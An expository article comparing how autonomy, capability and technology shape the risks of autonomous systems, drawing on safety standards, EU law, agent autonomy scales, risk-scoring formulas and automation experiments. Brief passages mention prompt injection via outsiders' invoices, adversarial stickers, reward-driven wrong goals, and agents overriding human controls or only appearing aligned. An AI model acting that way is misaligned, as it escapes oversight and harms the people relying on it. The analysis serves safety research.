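# How the Risks of Autonomous Systems Differ by Autonomy, Capability and Underlying Technology

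## Autonomy, capability and technology as parts of a risk profile

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard for human factors, defines automation as a device or system independently carrying out a function that a person used to carry out. This definition covers a thermostat, an autopilot, a factory robot, a driverless taxi, and a program that reads and answers a company's email. These systems differ in how far they act without a person, how much they can do, and what technology they use. If these differences also change how the systems fail, the accident record of autopilots is a poor guide to the email program, and a safety rule that works for one may do nothing for the other.

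A risk profile describes how a system can fail, how often, how badly, and who or what could stop the harm. Each distinct way of failing is a failure mode, such as a brake that sticks or a camera system that mistakes a person in a grey coat for a pillar. Calculating how often a system fails requires a measure of exposure, meaning the distance, hours or uses over which the failures occurred. Three collisions in a year are alarming for a cart that drove fifty kilometres but may be unremarkable for a fleet that drove a million.

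Who could stop the harm is the easiest part of a risk profile to leave out, because it depends partly on things outside the machine. Two identical robots have different risk profiles if one works beside a person with a hand on the stop button and the other works at night in an empty building. The risk also depends on whether anyone can undo the action afterwards. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, counts a coding agent's commits to a source-control repository, which keeps the earlier versions, as reversible. It counts an agent's control commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible.

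### Why autonomy, capability and technology are separate

A system's autonomy level is how much it decides and does without a person's approval or supervision. Its capability, often called its intelligence, is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do. A thermostat runs the heating for years without anyone approving its decisions, but it can only switch a heater on and off. A chess engine can beat any human player, but it only proposes moves, and a person decides whether to play them.

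Autonomy and capability can also vary separately in software. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent that can use only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums in the background, unwatched. It has high autonomy but very little power. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has more power and less autonomy. The paper argues that autonomy is a design decision, and illustrates this by sketching how one agent, given the same model, tools and request for a study of generative AI's economic impact, would behave at five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. Two levels up, the agent plans the work and consults the user. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the difference between capability and autonomy with an employee who can do a job alone but may still need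 a signature first.

Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, calls the thermostat automated but not autonomous, because it runs a fixed two-state controller toward a fixed goal and its temperature readings need no interpretation. He defines autonomy as the capacity to reach goals without human intervention while adapting to a changing environment, and concludes that it is "a kind of broad intelligence". That is a reasonable use of the word, but it includes much of capability in autonomy. We need the narrower meaning, how much happens without a person, to ask whether autonomy and capability affect risk separately.

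In real systems, autonomy and capability tend to increase together. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers define and measure such agents, Morris and colleagues (2023) tie higher levels of autonomy to advancing capability, and most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as a ceiling on the autonomy an organisation should permit. However, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the level of autonomy from its scope, the range of functions the system handles, and notes that the two can trade off because widening the scope may add functions the system cannot perform alone, so designers often keep it narrow. Comparing more and less autonomous systems therefore often also means comparing stronger and weaker ones, or broad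 and narrow ones, and any of these differences could explain a difference in accident rates.

A system's technology is the way it is built. In a rule-based system, engineers write the behaviour out in advance. In a learned model, they fit the behaviour to data. A software agent is a language model (a learned model that produces text) that plans steps and acts through software tools such as a browser or a payment system. Knowing a system's technology is not enough to tell how capable it is. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, notes that if the test of intelligence is the use of AI methods, a neural network that classifies images and a logic program that diagnoses faults both pass. He objects that this test is circular and ignores whether the system solves its problem. Knowing the technology is also not enough to tell how autonomous a system is. Sifakis wants to tie autonomy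 to what a system does instead of to specific techniques.

An embodied system, such as a robot or a car, moves matter. It may run on rules, learned models or both, so having a body is not a fourth type of technology. A car can use a learned model to recognise pedestrians and a written rule to brake when the gap closes. Having a body changes how badly a failure can hurt someone and how hard the failure is to undo, and it may add parts that wear out. It does not determine how the controller chooses what to do, which is where rules and learned models differ.

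### Scales of autonomy

The oldest scale still in wide use comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. Its ten levels describe how a person and a computer can share a decision. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level up, it announces the action in time for the person to stop it, and at a higher level it acts and reports afterwards. At the highest level, it does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone.

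A single ladder like this hides which part of the job is automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allows each its own level from fully manual to fully automatic. A program that marks suspicious shadows on an X-ray automates much of the analysis but none of the treatment. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "degree of automation" for how much is automated and how late the automation comes in the sequence from sensing to acting. The lumberjack effect, or routine-failure trade-off, is the claim that a higher degree of automation helps more while it works and leaves people worse off when it fails.

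The standard scale for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering body. Its one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), describes the levels by what the human must do. At Level 0, the car gives only warnings and momentary help. At Level 1, it supports the driver with either steering or speed. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the car handles both at once while the driver supervises constantly. At Level 3, the car drives under limited conditions, and the human must take over when prompted. Level 4 is driverless operation, in which the car drives only within set conditions but never needs the human to take over. The chart's example is a local driverless taxi. A Level 5 car would drive itself everywhere.

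SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines these levels by the roles that the design assigns to the human and the car, regardless of what either then does. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. An SAE level therefore specifies who is supposed to be watching the road, but not how well the car or the human performs.

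That assignment has legal and commercial consequences. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the driver is responsible at Level 2 and the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upward. S&P Global attributes BMW's decision to drop its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series to this liability, along with high cost and weak demand. People may still be involved at Level 4. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium on automated vehicles, published guidance in August on training the remote assistants who support driverless vehicles.

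Software agents have their own autonomy scales. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) lists a coarser scheme, with the human in the loop, on the loop or off the loop. Some researchers doubt that one dimension is enough. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) profile agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They warn that without gradations, regulators will hold very different agents to the same standards, creating needless barriers for some and leaving gaps in oversight of others.

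### Five kinds of failure

The same five kinds of failure can turn up in a car, a robot or an email program, though probably in different proportions.

- A random hardware fault is a part breaking at a moment nobody can predict: a bearing seizes, a sensor cable works loose. Engineers can estimate the rate from large numbers of parts, and can fit a spare.
- A design or specification error is a mistake that people made before the system ran. The system does what they built it to do, and will do it again whenever the same conditions return. An example is a stopping distance that someone calculated for dry concrete in a building where the floor is regularly wet.
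- A performance limit in an unforeseen situation involves no broken part and no slip in the design as written. The system's sensing or judgement is simply not good enough for what it has met. With learned models a common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those in use.
- A failure of supervision occurs when the supervisor, the person whose job is to watch the system and step in, misses the problem, reacts too late or does the wrong thing. Long uneventful watching makes this likelier, and so does lack of practice at the task the machine has taken over.
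- Competent pursuit of a wrong goal means that the system copes well with the situation and steers it to an outcome nobody wanted. A delivery robot whose training rewards deliveries per hour might settle on driving very close to people, because people jump aside.

Some of these categories overlap. A failure on a wet floor may be a design error or a performance limit, depending on what the designers could have foreseen, and investigators can disagree about that. A wrong goal often starts as a specification error, such as choosing to reward deliveries per hour, but training produces the harmful behaviour, which nobody specified. More capability tends to fix a performance limit, but it doesn't fix a wrong goal and may make things worse.

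Telling kinds of risk apart can require knowing why a system acted. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit because it has the wrong value for the limit, and one that does so because speeding looks like the best way to avoid an accident. A speed camera would record both in the same way. One accident can also involve several kinds of risk, as when a system reaches a performance limit after its supervisor has stopped watching.

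### A warehouse cart in six versions

Suppose a cart carries boxes between shelves and packing tables in a warehouse where people also walk. One version uses fixed rules to follow a stored map and stop when a laser scanner detects anything within a set distance. The other chooses its path and speed using cameras and a model trained on recordings of earlier trips. Either version can wait for a person's approval before each move (human in the loop), move unless someone stops it (on the loop), or move without human oversight (off the loop). The cart's size, load, top speed and job are the same in every case.

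| Version | What is likely to go wrong | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, asks before each move | The map lacks a rack that staff moved yesterday. The supervisor, after hundreds of sound requests, approves by reflex. | The supervisor, before anything happens, by looking at the aisle and not just the request |
| Rules, moves unless stopped | The stopping distance is too short on a wet floor, so the cart slides at the same spot every rainy day. | The supervisor, who can learn where the trouble spot is; anyone near the stop button |
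| Rules, moves alone | The same slide, on every cart with the same software, until somebody notices the pattern. | People nearby; a bumper switch; afterwards, an engineer who corrects the distance |
| Learned model, asks before each move | The model misses a person crouching behind a trolley, and the proposed route looks sensible on the screen. | The supervisor, but only with a view of what the model missed |
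| Learned model, moves unless stopped | A similar miss, at a place and time with no pattern that the supervisor could learn. | The supervisor, if the error shows early enough to react |
| Learned model, moves alone | Misses become more frequent after new lighting or new uniforms, or the cart passes too close to people because that saves time. | People nearby; a separate rule-based scanner that cuts the power; afterwards, engineers with new data, who cannot be sure that retraining has cured it |

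A wheel can seize in any of the six versions, so the table leaves this risk out. Prior approval does not protect against it, but a brake that closes when the power fails does.

These entries are hypotheses drawn from the definitions, not from data on actual carts, and they need to be tested against evidence from real systems. They amount roughly to a guess that technology mostly changes what goes wrong, while autonomy mostly changes who could stop it. A classification grid from the standards bodies ISO and IEC also treats the technology and the way people use it as separate axes.

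Zheng and colleagues expect the type of failure to change with autonomy. At the third level of their scale, failures are unwanted actions that a supervisor can still limit. At the fourth, where nobody approves individual steps, failures come more often from design or specification errors than from mistakes in execution. Another explanation for this pattern is that the design errors may already be present at the lower level, where a supervisor catches them before they do damage and so keeps them out of the incident log. Telling these explanations apart requires records of near misses and interventions as well as accidents.

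The table leaves out capability because all six carts do the same job. A more capable cart might load itself, use the lifts and cross the yard among lorries. It would probably make fewer mistakes on the old route, but it would also meet new situations, some with heavier traffic, so its total harm could rise or fall. The guess about technology is wrong if rule-based carts and carts that use learned models, doing the same job over the same distance, hit the same things at the same rate and respond to the same repairs.

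## Standards and scoring schemes that grade risk by technology and autonomy

Engineers have to judge the risk of a new system before they have data on its failures. For a warehouse cart, they usually start from a safety standard. For a software agent, a company may start from a questionnaire that converts answers about the agent into a risk tier. Both methods make assumptions about how technology and autonomy affect risk, and those assumptions determine which systems are tested rigorously and which pass after a short check.

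### Why learned models fit IEC 61508 badly

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for functional safety, the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. In their workshop presentation *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, Egawa and Mariani (2022) describe the standard as applicable to all kinds of industry. Protective systems carry out safety functions, each of which brings the machine to a safe state, or keeps it in one, when a specific hazardous event threatens. Examples include an emergency stop and the protective stop that halts a cart when a person steps in front of it.

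IEC 61508 covers both random hardware faults and systematic failures, such as those caused by design or specification errors. A central defence against systematic failures is to write down what the software must do and trace each requirement through the design, code and tests. For the rule-based cart, one requirement might be that the motor cuts out when the scanner reports an object within two metres. A reviewer can find the lines of code that do this, and a tester can place a box just inside the limit and then just outside it.

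The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) explains why this approach fails for learned models. Its text is identical to that of ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on AI in safety systems. During training, the chosen data and the loss function (a formula that scores the model's errors) replace the written specification. Engineers may want the model to detect every pedestrian, but they will struggle to list everything that counts as one, such as a person in a wheelchair. Without separate requirements, they cannot trace a particular behaviour back to a design decision.

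Fixes to a learned model are also hard to isolate. In conventional safety software, each identified risk usually has its own countermeasure, which engineers can test alone. With a learned model, the countermeasure may be extra training images. Adding pictures of people crouching behind trolleys might improve the cart's detection of crouching people but worsen its detection of people carrying boxes, so engineers have to test both again.

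Learned models are also harder to test. The structure of ordinary code roughly matches the structure of the problem, so testers can use it to choose their cases. Most learned models lack this match, so engineers rely on statistics. If the cart's model finds the person in all 3,000 independent test images, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. This limit holds only if the test images resemble what the cart will meet in the warehouse.

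Some failure modes are particular to complex models such as neural networks, which are learned models built from many layers of simple numerical units. An attacker can change an image in ways no person would notice and get a completely different answer from the model. Researchers have caused similar errors in the physical world by putting stickers on objects. TR 5469 also describes how a system might competently pursue the wrong goal. A camera system rewarded for detecting people might follow the same people around and miss critical events elsewhere.

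Learned models do not always compare badly. TR 5469 cites research showing that deep neural networks have low vulnerability to soft errors, which are temporary hardware faults that corrupt data without damaging the hardware. IEC 61508 also applies unchanged to much of the software around a model, including the arithmetic libraries and the compiled code that runs on the chip, so the difficulty is mostly in the model and its data.

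ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers performance limits under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It has developers search for dangerous situations they have not yet thought of, as well as known ones. By contrast, TR 5469 notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and some forbid it.

### The TR 5469 grid

TR 5469 classifies AI in safety systems by usage level and technology class. The usage level describes what the AI does in relation to a safety function. The technology class describes how far engineers can demonstrate the necessary safety properties with known methods. In Class I, existing functional-safety standards are enough. In Class II, engineers can identify extra requirements and methods to fill the gaps in those standards. In Class III, neither the existing standards nor any known extra methods are enough.

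The cart examples below are illustrations; the levels and prescriptions come from TR 5469.

| Usage level | Role of the AI, with an example from the cart | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can decide automatically: a model that triggers the stop | Existing standards | Existing risk-reduction concepts plus extra requirements | No sufficient method known |
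| A2 | Works inside the system but cannot decide automatically: a model that checks the scanner for faults | Existing standards | As above, for this level | No sufficient method known |
| B1 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function can decide automatically: a tool that generates the stopping rule | Existing standards | As above, for this level | No sufficient method known |
| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automatic decision: a tool that suggests test cases | Existing standards | As above, for this level | No sufficient method known |
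| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly: a route planner that changes how often the stop has to act | Existing standards | As above, for this level | No sufficient method known |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function: a delivery scheduler on an isolated computer | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The grid gives engineers a route to follow but does not specify the requirements. In the Class II column, they have to work out the requirements for each usage level from existing risk-reduction concepts and the research that TR 5469 reviews. At Levels A1 to C, the AI may learn only during development, so a model that keeps learning in use is acceptable only at Level D.

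The technology classes do not match the division between rule-based systems and learned models. Class I includes models whose parameters engineers set by hand, but it can also include models whose learned parameters engineers have analysed and verified. Decision trees can grow too complex to follow in real applications, despite their reputation for being easy to inspect. A single component can span several classes, because a neural network in Class II or III may run on Class I software libraries.

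Class III exists because engineers may not know which properties would make a complex model safe enough, or how to show that the model has them. The class therefore reflects what was known when ISO and IEC published the report. If a new technique let people fully explain a network's behaviour, that network could move to Class I. Today's large language models would probably belong in Class III if used to trigger a safety function directly.

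Level D avoids the problem by separating the AI from the safety function, for example with a sandbox, which limits what a program can access. Engineers then have to prove only that the separation holds and that the conventional safety function works, so the model's class no longer matters.

Under TR 5469, a system must reach the same level of safety whether or not it contains AI, but the technology changes what evidence engineers need to show that it does. The grid therefore does not imply that learned models fail more often than written rules, and it is a poor source for estimating accident rates. It leaves open the guess from the cart example that technology mostly changes what goes wrong.

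TR 5469 offers guidance and presents its grid as an example. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set requirements. Such work can run late. In November 2022, Egawa and Mariani expected TR 5469 to appear in the summer of 2023, but it is dated 2024. For future editions of the software part of IEC 61508, the IEC is also reviewing the entries on using AI to correct faults and on systems that reconfigure themselves while running.

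### Two protective stops for one cart

One of TR 5469's worked examples closely resembles the warehouse cart. A mobile platform carries materials around a warehouse, and its cameras send images to a neural network that estimates how far away things are. Ordinary software turns the estimates into a three-dimensional view and stops the motor if anything is too close. TR 5469 puts the network at Level A1 because it works inside the safety function and the decision is automatic. The network is in Class II because engineers can find methods for each property that matters, such as robustness to disturbed images and performance in a warehouse that differs from the training data.

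A second version of the cart could use a laser scanner and a written distance limit. It would do the same job at the same usage level, but it would be in Class I because engineers choose the limit themselves. Under a strict reading, a simple threshold might not count as AI and so would not belong on the grid. The two versions need different evidence. For the camera version, engineers must also define a correct output for each input, choose the range of inputs to test, and decide in advance when they have tested enough.

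Existing standards for safety sensors partly solve the camera version's specification problem. They define a person as detected when a certain number of pixels or measurements return a value within a set tolerance. Engineers can apply that definition to a laser or a neural network, but they still have to show that the network meets it in an unfamiliar building.

In a third version, the learned model steers and the laser scanner stops the cart. If the two are fully separate, the model is at Level D. However, if the model learns to pass close to people because that saves time, the scanner has to stop the cart more often, and TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as an example of Level C. If the stop fails once in 10,000 uses, it fails about once every 1,000 days at 10 uses a day, but about once every 100 days at 100 uses a day, even though the scanner is unchanged.

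Limiting a model from outside has other drawbacks. A very tight limit removes the benefit of using the model, because the cart behaves like the limiter. A loose limit may act too late because a loaded cart cannot stop instantly, so engineers have to calculate the speeds and positions from which it can still stop safely. The limiter also protects only against hazards that someone identified beforehand.

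The three versions of the cart do not differ in whether a person watches it. The grid's usage levels cover automatic decisions inside the safety function, and TR 5469 treats human supervision as a separate factor. It warns that a human in the loop may not reduce the risk enough and may even add to it. In its example, a driver takes over from a slow-moving automated car without realizing that it has slowed down because of black ice. Fisher and colleagues observed in 2020 that most standards existing at the time contained little or nothing about autonomy.

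### What EU law sorts by

The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) summarises it as a four-tier classification with binding obligations for high-risk systems. Software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk, while a spam filter that uses the same kind of model is not. Technology affects whether the Act applies at all, because its recitals exclude systems that only follow rules defined by people to carry out operations automatically. A company that ranks applicants with a hand-written points formula may therefore be outside the Act, although an applicant it wrongly rejects suffers the same harm. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply.

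The EU Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, applies from January 2027. It instead requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partially "self-evolving" through machine learning. That could cover the cart's camera-based stop, but not the laser and its written limit. It is debatable whether the rule covers a model that engineers train once and then freeze, since its behaviour came from learning but no longer evolves. TR 5469 separates these cases more clearly, by whether the model learns during development or in use.

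### Autonomy scales for software agents

Software agents are hard to fit into any of these categories. Liu and colleagues consider the AI Act ill-suited to agents because it predates their spread. Agents also fit poorly with TR 5469's condition that learning happens only during development. In *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for financial institutions, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out that an outside provider usually controls the language model behind an agent and can replace it at any time. An agent that has passed validation may then run on a different model without any change by the company using it. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose suspending the agent after each such update until it passes validation again.

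Most schemes designed for agents start from autonomy. Feng and colleagues grade agents by five user roles, which differ in what a person can still do when something goes wrong. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, while a consultant may only be able to pause the agent and send it comments. An approver has to act only when the agent reaches certain risky steps, and an observer can only monitor. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" recording how an agent behaves, for use in risk assessments. The roles alone do not indicate how much damage an error would do, because an observer might be watching an agent that sorts photographs or one that trades shares.

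In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade agents by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model acts as a router, choosing between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses a tool and the tool's inputs. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

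Mitchell and colleagues argue against the highest level of autonomy partly because language models make mistakes that look correct. At the third level, a mistake can lead the agent to use the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, one mistake feeds into the next step, and the errors build up. If the agent can also write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance, it may be able to override the controls people rely on to stop it. Misplaced trust makes this worse, because people who trust an unsafe system give it more to damage. They accept that some benefits, such as the amount of help an agent can give, also grow with autonomy, but they judge that agents with some human control have a better balance of risks and benefits.

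Mitchell and colleagues gathered statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies, news articles and research, and sorted the claimed benefits and risks by the values they affect, such as safety and privacy. Their work supports the claim that giving agents more control opens more ways for things to go wrong, but they did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm or compare them with people doing the same work.

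Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something developers can choose. A developer might, for example, let a coding agent write and run its own programs inside a sealed test environment but require approval for anything that leaves it. Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels puts an agent that writes and runs new code at the top, though their definition of full autonomy also requires the code to go beyond predefined constraints. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the same agent could be at the approver level or lower. The disagreement is over whether the sealed environment and the approval step still constrain a capable agent when the developer is busy.

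Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, use a five-level scale that mixes autonomy with capability. Agents move up by gaining memory, planning and the ability to revise their own strategies. Voice assistants such as Siri are typically at the second level, and AutoGPT, an early agent that plans and carries out chains of tasks, is at the third. The highest level requires alignment with human values, although Su, Luo and colleagues warn that an agent may only appear aligned. The scale cannot separate the effect of autonomy from that of capability, and its highest level includes good behaviour by definition.

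The labels of these scales are easy to confuse. Su and colleagues call their second level "consultant" and their third "collaborator", referring to the agent's role. Feng and colleagues use the same two labels for these levels in the opposite order, referring to the user's role.

### Scoring one payment agent

Two schemes from 2026 turn an agent's properties into a tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj start with an impact score, I, from 1 to 10, for the worst harm an error could do. An autonomy score, A, runs from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). The tool score, T, adds up the agent's tools after weighting them by severity: 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading outside data, 2.5 for making reversible changes, and 5 for irreversible ones. It has a ceiling of 20. The total is:

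R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, the riskiest. Agents that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

An agent might pay suppliers by wire transfer, sending each payment after a delay unless an employee stops it. Narayanan and Nagaraj reserve an impact score of 10 for agents that can write directly to systems such as trading platforms without human confirmation, which describes this agent reasonably well. Its autonomy score is 2 because payments proceed after a timeout, and its tool score is 5 because it has a single wire-transfer tool. The total is 0.6 × (10 × 2) + 0.4 × 5 = 14.0, which puts the agent in the lowest-risk tier.

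The tier determines which tests an agent must undergo. Tier 1 agents must be tested against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. The only behavioural requirement for Tier 3 is a check on the distribution of outputs. The payment agent would therefore skip the injection test, even though it reads invoices written by outsiders, which would be an obvious place to hide instructions.

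Approval of every action has an even stronger effect. With A = 1, the highest possible total is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so an agent that needs approval for everything is always in Tier 3, however much damage it could do. The formula therefore assumes that human approval works. If employees approve payments without checking them, the score is too low for the agents that handle the most money.

By contrast, ARC, the scheme from Liu and colleagues, rates the payment agent as high-risk. It scores agents from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority, the scale of possible harm, reversibility and data sensitivity. An agent is in Tier 3, the high-risk tier, if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at Feng and colleagues' observer level. It is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2, and in Tier 1 if every score is 1. These tiers are numbered in the opposite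 order to Narayanan and Nagaraj's. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3 for action authority, which is enough on its own to put the payment agent in Tier 3.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the payment agent falls |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Between approver and observer, because an employee can stop a payment but does not have to approve it |
| Mitchell and colleagues | How much of the program the model controls | Probably a multi-step agent, the fourth of five levels |
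| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Impact, autonomy and tools in one total | 14.0 out of 38, the lowest-risk tier |
| Liu and colleagues | The highest score on any dimension | The high-risk tier |

Both scoring papers also cover risk that spreads between agents. Under ARC, a group of agents takes the highest tier among its members. Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme blocks every agent that depends, directly or through others, on one that has failed its validation. In their simulation, this blocks a low-scoring agent that only formats reports, because the agents that supply its data have a problem. Assessing the formatting agent only on its own autonomy and capability would miss that risk.

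### Problems with multiplying and averaging ranks

It makes sense to multiply a probability by a loss. If one payment in 1,000 goes wrong and each error costs €50,000, the average cost is €50 per payment. But the impact and autonomy scores are ranks, which only show which of two things is higher. An autonomy score of 4 does not mean twice as much autonomy or risk as a score of 2, and neither number is a probability of harm.

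The choice of numbers can therefore affect which agent looks riskier. The payment agent has an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 2, which multiply to 20. An agent with an impact of 5 and no human review scores 5 × 5 = 25, so it ranks higher before the tools are counted. If each step on the impact scale doubles the possible loss, the impact values become 512 for the payment agent and 16 for the other. The products are then 1,024 and 80, and the payment agent ranks higher.

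Adding ranks creates a similar problem. The tool weights count one irreversible wire-transfer tool the same as ten tools that only read internal data. Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the tool score so that long lists of harmless tools don't inflate the result, and they claim that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. Their calculation shows only that the tool term adds at most 8 points and so cannot reach the Tier 2 cut-off by itself.

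An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy score of 3 has 12.6 points, which puts it in Tier 3. Giving it 14 read-only internal tools adds 2.8 points, which raises its total to 15.4 and moves it to Tier 2. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's list of 17 invented agents, five of the six in Tier 2 would drop to Tier 3 without their tool scores.

ARC avoids most of these problems because the highest score decides the tier. Liu and colleagues also calculate an average and write that it helps separate low risk from medium risk, but under their rules it never does. If every score is 1, the average is 1 and the agent is low-risk. If the highest score is 2 or 3, that score alone sets the tier.

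Using the highest score gives a 3 for data sensitivity the same weight as a 3 for irreversible physical harm. In Liu and colleagues' examples, a decision-support tool that only advises people is in the same high-risk tier as autonomous vehicles because it handles regulated data. Four of the seven example agents are high-risk and none is low-risk, so the tiers give a company little help in deciding which agents to examine first.

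A single scoring mistake can also change the result. If an assessor had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each of the twelve dimensions, an agent that deserves no 3s would have a 46 per cent chance of being placed in the high-risk tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may interpret the scoring differently.

Their own examples show how easily this happens. They say transaction agents can execute financial actions but give their example agent a 1 for action authority, which the rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. Following the rubric would probably move that agent from medium to high risk. They also expect code-completion tools to be low-risk in one table but rate one as medium-risk in another.

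### Evidence from real failures, and the case for triage

None of these schemes comes with a test against real failures. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, the failure of one agent blocks exactly six agents that depend on it, but this follows directly from the blocking rule and does not test whether the scores predict harm. They describe the ceiling on the tool score as a design choice that a real institution should calibrate against its own data. Liu and colleagues scored typical configurations of each agent type and call the results illustrative. Feng and colleagues offer a conceptual framework, and TR 5469's worked examples show how to classify a system but do not track it once it is in use.

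A proper test of a scoring scheme would score a large number of agents before deployment and then count harms and near misses per thousand tasks. If the tiers work, higher-risk tiers should have more failures or worse ones. Comparing tiers is difficult because high-risk agents get stricter controls, which could make them look safer than low-risk agents in the accident figures. Recording the errors that the controls caught would help separate the agents' own failures from the effect of the controls. Two assessors should also score the same agents independently to show whether their scores agree.

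One reason to use such schemes anyway is that someone has to decide which agents to examine before failure data exist. A questionnaire takes little effort, and filling it in forces a company to list what an agent can reach, which of its actions are irreversible and who is watching. Liu and colleagues suggest using ARC when a company buys or deploys an agent, and repeating it when the agent's tools, data access or deployment changes. They argue that no number of low scores should cancel out one serious risk, and that finding such a risk early gives developers time to build safeguards. They also acknowledge the concern that strict tiers could discourage useful products. Their example is voice technology in Britain's National Health Service. The technology had high-risk features but, in their view, greatly improved clinical efficiency.

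A triage scheme can still work if it ranks some agents incorrectly. Sending a harmless agent for extra review wastes some time, but giving a dangerous one only the short check can allow the harm that the scheme exists to prevent. The payment agent's score of 14.0 leads to this second mistake. Placing every agent with an irreversible tool in at least the middle tier, whatever its total score, would fix it.

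## Experiments that vary the degree of automation

Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula assumes that people notice the errors they have the power to stop. Human-factors researchers have tested this for decades by giving people the same task with different amounts of automation, making something go wrong, and measuring how well they recover. Keeping the task the same separates the effect of autonomy from the effect of task difficulty, which is rarely possible with accident records.

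### How reliable automation can weaken its supervisor

Slides hosted by NASA give three reasons why people recover poorly when automation fails, as the routine-failure trade-off predicts: they don't notice that something is wrong, they don't understand what it is, or they have lost the skill to take over.

In the warehouse, a supervisor who has watched the cart make thousands of trips without a problem looks at the screen less often, so she may notice late that it has turned into the wrong aisle. She then has to work out where it was heading and why. She would probably know if she had chosen the route herself, because people remember their own choices better than choices they only watched something else make. If she has to steer the cart by hand, she will be slower after a year without practice. Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what a system is doing now, what is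 around it and what is likely to happen next.

Experiments that last a few hours can test noticing and understanding, but not the loss of a skill over months. Most participants are students who learned the task for the experiment, so they had little skill to lose. These experiments may therefore understate the problem for workers who no longer practise and overstate it for experts who still practise.

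In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran by itself until one of nine malfunctions, such as a leaking valve, set off an alarm. The students had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair. One group worked without help. The others had an aid that either named the fault, named it and listed the steps to take, or did both and carried out the steps once the student confirmed.

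The students performed better and reported less workload with an aid, and the size of these benefits depended on how much the aid did. When the aid stopped working altogether, only students who had used the most automated version had trouble returning to manual control.

When an aid gave a wrong diagnosis, however, students tended to check too little and follow it, regardless of the degree of automation. In earlier experiments that Manzey and his colleagues cite, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, mostly without checking it properly. Participants were more likely to skip the checks if the aid had never failed during their training.

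Breakdowns and wrong advice therefore need separate treatment, because users can see when an aid has stopped, but an aid that gives wrong advice appears to be working normally.

### The 2014 meta-analysis

The main evidence for the trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe it as their test of the lumberjack effect.

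The systems ranged from air traffic control aids to drone controls, so the researchers ranked the conditions only within each experiment. Manual control ranked lowest. One system ranked above another if it automated a later stage of the work, or more of the same stage, or both. This rule cannot rank a system that automates a lot of an early stage against one that automates a little of a later stage, but none of the 18 experiments included such a pair.

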